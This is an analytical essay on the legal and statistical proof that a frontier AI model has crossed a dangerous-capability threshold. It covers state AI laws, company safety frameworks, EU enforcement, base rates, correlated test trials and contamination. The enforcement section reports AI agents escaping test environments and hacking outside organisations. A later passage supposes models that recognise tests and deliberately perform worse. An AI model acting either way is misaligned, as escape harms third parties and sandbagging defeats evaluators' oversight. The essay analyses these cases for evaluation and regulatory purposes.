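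New York's attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A case under that rule would have required proof about the model itself. The final version follows California's approach and leaves the rule out.

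A violation in either state therefore usually depends on what the developer did, not on what its model can do. In California, though, the wording of a company's framework could make the model's ability relevant. Suppose a company promises extra security for any model that scores above 60 per cent on a certain biology test. If a model scores 65 per cent and the company does nothing, the attorney general only has to prove the score and the omission. If the company had promised extra security for any model that "can significantly help a novice make a weapon", the attorney general would have to prove that the model can. If it had promised to act whenever it couldn't rule this out, the question would be about the company's own evidence.

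This gives developers some reason to write vague thresholds, because a breach of a vague promise is hard to prove. A model's capability could also matter if its developer announced that it posed no catastrophic risk, because a court might have to decide whether that statement was false. But California excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so the developer could be wrong about its model without breaking the law.

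### Company thresholds and precautionary decisions

The companies' thresholds describe abilities much more directly. In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then use them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, beyond the help other tools offered. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare.

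None of these thresholds is a test score, so companies combine scores with experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, studies of how much it improves people's work, and judgments about what would happen outside a laboratory. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews this evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The same company usually builds the model, runs many of the tests and interprets the results.

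Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. It did the latter with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which included better protection against theft of the model and filters against weapons-related requests. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

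OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

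By contrast, Google DeepMind concluded in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level for cyber attacks. The model had passed an alert threshold, so the company tested it more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions about Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without finding that those models had crossed the line. Suppose a company thinks that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is nineteen times as bad as protecting a harmless one. On Kaplan's formula, it should apply the safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds .05, even if it is almost 95 per cent confident that the model is harmless. The same ratio gave a threshold of .95 for convicting Nesson's prisoner, but here the worse mistake is failing to act.

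A company's decision to apply safeguards as a precaution is at most modest evidence that a model has crossed the dangerous-capability line. Suppose the company applies safeguards to every model that has crossed the line and to half of those that haven't. The likelihood ratio of its decision is then 1 divided by .5, or 2. If the probability that a model had crossed the line was .2 before the decision, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to about .33.

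Treating the decision as an admission would also give companies a reason to leave the safeguards off. American courts already recognise a similar problem after accidents. If a landlord repairs a staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent. That rule doesn't cover safeguards that a company applies before anyone is hurt, but the concern about discouraging safety measures applies to them too.

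### Enforcement so far

As of 6 December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled that a named AI model crossed a capability line. In the EU, such a ruling is unnecessary for most of the largest models because the Act's presumption classifies them without a Commission decision. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model could be listed simply because its provider reported enough computation.

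The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and may use its formal powers if the discussions aren't enough.

The first serious test of the EU's AI Act concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Claude attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and the Act exempts research.

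In October the Commission asked both companies for information. It was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The incidents show that the models could break into at least some outside systems, but that case would be about what the companies did to prevent the hacks. The Commission could find their precautions inadequate without deciding whether any model had reached a particular level of ability.

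## Whether evaluation statistics could prove that one model crossed the line

If a regulator had to prove that a particular model had crossed a capability threshold, most of its evidence would be statistics, which could be of very different kinds. Class statistics are figures about other models that resemble the one in question, for example in training compute. Own-trial results come from the model itself. After an attack, the regulator might also want to use a developer's market share to show that the developer's model had helped the attacker.

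### Inferring ability from other models

Suppose 50 models took more than a certain amount of compute to train, and 45 of them pass a test of some dangerous ability. A developer then trains a 51st, which nobody tests. If nothing else distinguishes it from the others, the probability that it would pass is about .9. The case resembles the Gatecrasher, since a regulator that inferred the ability from compute alone would have been wrong about five of the first 50 models.

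Unlike a seat in the stands, compute helps to cause the property in question. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how strong that connection is, using 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, but only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809.

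Much of the remaining variation is between models that a regulator could hardly tell apart by compute, developer and release period. After allowing for these factors, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th percentile. On their figures, if the less efficient of two such models scored 40 per cent, the other would score about 70 per cent, so a line at 60 per cent would separate them.

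Compute therefore falls well short of the guarantee Thomson wanted. A finding about the 51st model, like the EU's presumption, would also not be sensitive, unless a much smaller training run was the most likely way for the model to have turned out weak.

Normic support is harder to judge. If a huge training run produced a model that was bad at everything, its developer would look for an explanation. But a model could be strong in general and weak at one dangerous task because its developer had left out the relevant data, which is fairly ordinary. Compute may therefore give normic support to the claim that a model is generally capable, but little or none to the claim that it has a particular dangerous ability. Di Bello and colleagues made a similar distinction between evidence that someone commits burglaries and evidence that he committed a particular burglary.

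The probability also depends on the reference class. Suppose 42 of the 50 models are general assistants, all of which pass, and eight are specialised models, of which only three pass. The overall share is still 45 in 50. But if the 51st model is specialised, the better estimate is three in eight, or .375, and the regulator loses even on the civil standard.

A regulator could make a much better prediction by adding the model's own scores on harmless tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or standard tests. They found that two numbers per model explained over 90 per cent of the variation on benchmarks the models shared. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' results and a few of each new model's own scores. The typical error was 4.8 percentage points with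 five of the new model's scores and 2.6 with ten.

Suppose this method predicts that a model will score 65 on a test where the line is 60. If errors are equally likely in either direction, about a quarter of actual scores will be more than 4.8 points below the prediction, so the probability that the model is over the line is about .75. That meets the civil standard of proof, even though nobody has run the test on the model.

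This evidence is only partly sensitive. A generally weak model would have scored lower on the harmless tests, but a model that lacked only the dangerous ability might have scored the same. *AI Cartography* (2026) finds that a single general factor accounts for much of what benchmarks have in common, but that two models with identical scores can have different abilities. General scores can also understate a specific ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) repeats a warning from the research group Epoch AI that narrow models can rank low on Epoch's general index even though they are very capable in their own field. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their predictions depend on having similar models to compare with, so the method is probably least reliable for an unusual model.

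Training compute also misses some capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to get advanced abilities while staying below a compute threshold, such as training a smaller model further or letting a model do more computation while it answers. It recommends using training compute only as a first screen.

A simpler reason not to rest a finding on class statistics is that somebody can usually test the model. The rodeo organisers can't go back and watch A enter, but a regulator with access to the 51st model could run the test. If the regulator relies on the other 50 instead, Posner's suspicions about plaintiffs who bring only a market share apply in full. Relying on class statistics also gives developers poor incentives, because one that carefully removed dangerous material from its training data would gain nothing by it. Class statistics are easier to defend before training has finished,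 or after a developer has deleted the model.

### Whose model helped the attacker

Suppose investigators know that an AI model helped someone carry out an attack, but can't tell which model it was. One developer has 80 per cent of the market. This is the same problem as Blue Bus, except that inferring a developer's share of attacks from its share of the market is even less reliable than inferring a bus company's share of accidents from its share of buses.

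Differences in safeguards can greatly change the probability that a particular developer's model helped an attacker. Suppose the largest developer has 80 per cent of the market, attackers choose models in proportion to market share, and the largest developer's safeguards stop 95 per cent of their requests while other developers' safeguards stop none. Of every hundred requests, 80 go to the largest developer and four get through. The other 20 go elsewhere and all get through. The probability that the largest developer's model helped is then 4/24, or about .17. Attackers who know about the safeguards would avoid that developer, which would lower the figure further.

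Logs, the records a company keeps of what users ask and what the model answers, may provide better evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes such records as the primary source of information about how people use a system in practice, and it also describes disputes over keeping them. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company in 2025 to retain its output logs even when users had deleted the chats, and OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. A log containing the attacker's questions would be much better evidence than a market share, because it would not exist if the attacker had used another company's model. But if the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer, its developer would have no log to produce.

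Identifying the model an attacker used would not show that it had crossed a capability line, because the attacker may have used it only to translate a manual, which many harmless models can do.

### Two hundred trials

Results from trials of the model itself avoid most of these problems. Suppose the law sets the line at a 50 per cent success rate on a certain kind of task, and the model succeeds in 130 of 200 trials, or 65 per cent. As with a sample from a consignment of goods, a finding based on the trials is sensitive, and the fact to be proved is itself a rate.

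If the 200 trials are independent, the standard error of the success rate is

√(.65 × .35 / 200) ≈ .034.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 58 to 72 per cent. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would do this well in about one in 75,000 such tests.

But suppose the evaluators used only 20 tasks and ran each one ten times. A model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. The correlation between runs of the same task, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all the runs of a task always have the same result. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for the effect. With *R* runs per task, the variance is larger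 than it would be with independent trials by a factor of

1 + (*R* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is .5, this is 1 + 9 × .5, or 5.5. The 200 trials then give as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5), and the interval runs from about 49 to 81 per cent. A model exactly on the line would do at least this well about 4 per cent of the time.

The correlation could well be higher than .5. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts, and measured correlations between .59 and .95, with a median of .74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of the problems. At the median correlation, the 200 trials would provide only as much information as 26 independent trials.

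The right interval also depends on what someone wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The table applies this distinction to the 130 successes.

| Question | Assumption | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it succeed on tasks of this kind? | 200 independent trials | 58–72% |
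| How often does it succeed on tasks of this kind? | 20 tasks, 10 runs each, ρ = .5 | 49–81% |
| How often does it succeed on tasks of this kind? | 20 tasks, 10 runs each, ρ = .74 | 47–83% |
| How often does it succeed on these 20 tasks? | 10 runs each, ρ = .5 | 60–70% |

This model would clearly have crossed a legal line set at half of a fixed list of 20 tasks. If the line were half of all tasks of that kind, the case would be closer. More repeats would hardly help, because even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would narrow the interval only to about 50 to 80 per cent. Running 200 different tasks once each would bring it back to 58 to 72 per cent.

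These calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample. An inspector takes care to draw one from a consignment, but test makers often use whatever tasks are available. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which 27 per cent of benchmarks relied partly on such convenience samples. With a sample like that, an interval for "tasks of this kind" may be too narrow or centred on the wrong number.

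The uncertainty in real evaluations can be larger than in the example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) put this at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law had drawn the line at four hours, the best estimate would have been above it, but the interval would also have included values far below it.

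The choice of tasks accounts for most of that width. According to a later analysis by METR (2026), the test has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. To calculate the interval, METR resamples whole families first, then tasks and then attempts, so that it doesn't treat repeats as new evidence. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to just over 7. If the line had been eight hours, the result would have depended on whether the public tasks were included, and METR considers either choice reasonable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

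### What the 95 per cent means

The figure in a 95 per cent interval describes the procedure that produced the interval. If evaluators used that procedure repeatedly, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. It doesn't follow that any particular interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing it, so an interval that lies wholly above the line doesn't establish a 95 per cent probability that the model has crossed it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), which measures what different models cost to run, warns against reading its own intervals this way.

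Suppose evaluators test a thousand models that all succeed on exactly half of the relevant tasks. By luck, about 25 of the 95 per cent confidence intervals will lie wholly above 50 per cent. None of those 25 models has exceeded the line, so anyone who gave each a .95 probability of having exceeded it would be wrong every time.

The regulator can still win if the interval includes the line. With 20 tasks and a correlation of .5, the interval starts at 49 per cent. But if every possible success rate was equally likely before the test, the probability that this model's true rate is above one half is about .97. Scientists demand high confidence to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, whereas a civil court ordinarily requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

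The assumption that every success rate was equally likely is a prior, though, and often a poor one, so the class statistics become relevant again. Suppose 90 per cent of models above the line pass a certain test, as do 10 per cent of models below it. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of .9 divided by .1, or 9.

If the model belongs to a class in which nine in ten are above the line, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and a pass raises them to 81 to 1, a probability of .99. If only one in five of the class are above the line, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a pass raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of .69. In a group of a thousand such models, 180 of the 200 above the line pass, but so do 80 of the 800 below it, so only 180 of the 260 that pass are above the line.

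The same result therefore makes it much more probable that one model crossed the line than that another did, solely because the base rates among other models differ. A developer could object that this is guilt by association, but the objection is weaker than in the Gatecrasher because the evidence now includes the model's own result, which the developer can answer with more tests. A court that wanted to avoid base rates could start from even odds, as Cheng proposes, and would get a probability of .9 in both cases. But even odds assume a base rate of one half, which may be much too high for an ordinary model.

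A court would also need to know how many tests each side had run, because repeated testing makes a misleading result more likely. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a company that repeatedly withdraws a system and resubmits it for a fresh test. If an unacceptable system has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. The same problem would arise if a regulator ran ten different tests on a harmless model and reported only the alarming result.

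### From a score to a danger

A model could score well above 50 per cent on a test and still not be dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test about what happens outside it. The sample has to be large enough, the test has to resemble real use, and success has to reflect a general property of the model, not just that it has learned to pass the test. Running more trials helps only with the first condition.

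The gap can be large in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on a test about virology laboratory problems, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such models helps novices in the laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other half only the internet.

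Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the results are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times, and those with models usually got further through the steps, so the results don't show that the models were useless. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger. But a regulator would have had trouble defending an inference from the test scores that these models greatly helped novices in the laboratory.

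*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a different result for work done on a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The same family of models might therefore cross a line set for planning and analysis but not one set for laboratory work.

The choice of criterion can matter just as much within a single study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon model before release in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They fixed their criteria in advance, had non-experts write attack plans with or without the model, and had specialists grade the plans without knowing who had used it. Some of the instructions in every area were as good as an expert's, but the radiological area was the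 only one where the model made plans materially better than public tools did. The model would therefore have crossed the line in all four areas under a rule about expert-level instructions, but in only one under a rule about added help.

Gupta and colleagues also separate early warning signs from confirmed findings, and courts should probably do the same. A small trial can help a developer decide on precautions even if it proves very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned a dangerous biological project with either the company's model or a rival's. The trial had few participants and one large outlier, and its results were not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. This conclusion is too strong, because a trial too small to detect a difference can't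 establish that there is none. Comparing two models also doesn't by itself show whether either is more useful than a search engine.

Evaluators often can't test the real harm, so they use a safer task as a proxy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking proxies by comparing, across many pairs of tasks, how much AI helps people with the proxy and with the real task. It recommends a minimum correlation of .25, at which results on the proxy account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in results on the real task. That may be enough for choosing what to study next, but a court would want a much closer connection.

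Another threat is contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions. The model may have memorised the answers and would then pass whether or not it had the ability. A finding based on that test would not be sensitive, even though the results came from the model itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports one remedy, a programme announced in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have never seen.

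Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes the effort made to draw out a model's ability among its checks on whether a study is valid. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If the line is set at 50 per cent, the model is over it when the rule allows ten attempts but well under it when the rule allows only one. deVadoss therefore argues that a claim should cover a fixed configuration, including the model's version, prompts, tools and resource limits.

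Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model's true success rate is 65 per cent, but it recognises half of the trials as tests and succeeds only half as often in those. Its measured rate will be about 49 per cent, just under the line, and running more trials of the same kind will not correct the error.

These problems weaken failures more than passes as evidence, because a model can easily fail a test of an ability it has but can't easily pass a test of one it lacks, unless the answers have leaked or it is lucky. Kaur reaches a related conclusion about whether a model can do something at all. If a procedure wrongly reports a success one time in a hundred, a reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of about 100, whereas finding no success may be almost as probable for a capable model as for an incapable one. Trials are therefore better at proving that a model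 crossed a line than that it did not, at least when the line concerns the test task itself.

### When the developer holds the better evidence

A regulator or an injured person will often have only part of the evidence. The developer has the model, the training data, the internal test results and the logs, and usually more computers and experts. Cen and colleagues call this imbalance the "privatization of proof". A claimant has to show why access to the developer's evidence is necessary, but often can't do that without first seeing the evidence.

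Criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA samples, offer a close parallel. Defendants wanted to examine its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 cases where the parties fought over it. A California court thought that published studies were enough for the defence. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021 and noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies. Evaluations that AI companies run on their own models raise the same worry about independence.

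The missing evidence can count against the developer. Kaye's inference about a plaintiff who offers only market-share evidence applies equally to a defendant who won't open its files. Suppose a developer would allow outside testing 80 per cent of the time if its model were below the line, and 30 per cent of the time if it were above. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of .7 divided by .2, or 3.5. If a pass on the earlier test had made it .69 probable that the model was over the line, the refusal would raise this to .89.

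The numbers are invented, and real refusals may prove much less. Developers have trade secrets and users' privacy to protect, so they might refuse almost every request whatever their models could do. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. Obtaining the evidence would be better than relying on a refusal. Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone with enough computing power who can question the model as often as necessary may not need its weights or source code. In the EU, the European Commission's power to demand access would make it harder for a developer to rely on secrecy and for the Commission to justify a case built only on class statistics.

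### Whether trials could be enough

There is a good case that own-trial results could be enough by themselves. Nobody can directly witness a success rate, so even an engineer who testified that the model was dangerous would be relying on what it had done in trials, perhaps only a few and badly recorded. If courts refused to rely on test statistics, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a model had crossed a line of this kind. The developer can also repeat the test, which the man in Nesson's prison yard can't do. Relying on these results also gives developers a reason to make their models safer, because a model without the dangerous ability would normally get a lower score.

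Smith's standard is an obstacle here, as it is with DNA, because a model below the line could do well through luck alone, and luck needs no special explanation. But with 200 independent tasks, the chance of that much luck is tiny, and courts already accept laboratory evidence with similar odds of coincidence.

The best argument against sufficiency is that the small chance of passing by luck doesn't account for faults in the test itself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the questions leaked, or that some other fault would let any model pass. Even with ten thousand trials, a pass then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 10, since one in ten models without the ability would pass anyway. A prior probability of .2 would rise to only .71. Steele and Colyvan raise the same worry about DNA laboratories, but it is more serious here because the methods are so new. NIST's *Towards Best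 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

A second test would help more than a larger first one. Suppose a different group writes new tasks, keeps them secret and gets the same result. If its test has an independent 10 per cent chance of a fault, the combined likelihood ratio is about 100, and the probability rises from .2 to .96. That should satisfy a civil court if the law defines the line as a success rate on tasks of that kind. If the line is the ability to help a novice make a weapon, the two tests may share a fault, because both could use written questions that are weak evidence about laboratory work. The .96 would then be too high, and the regulator would also need a trial with people.
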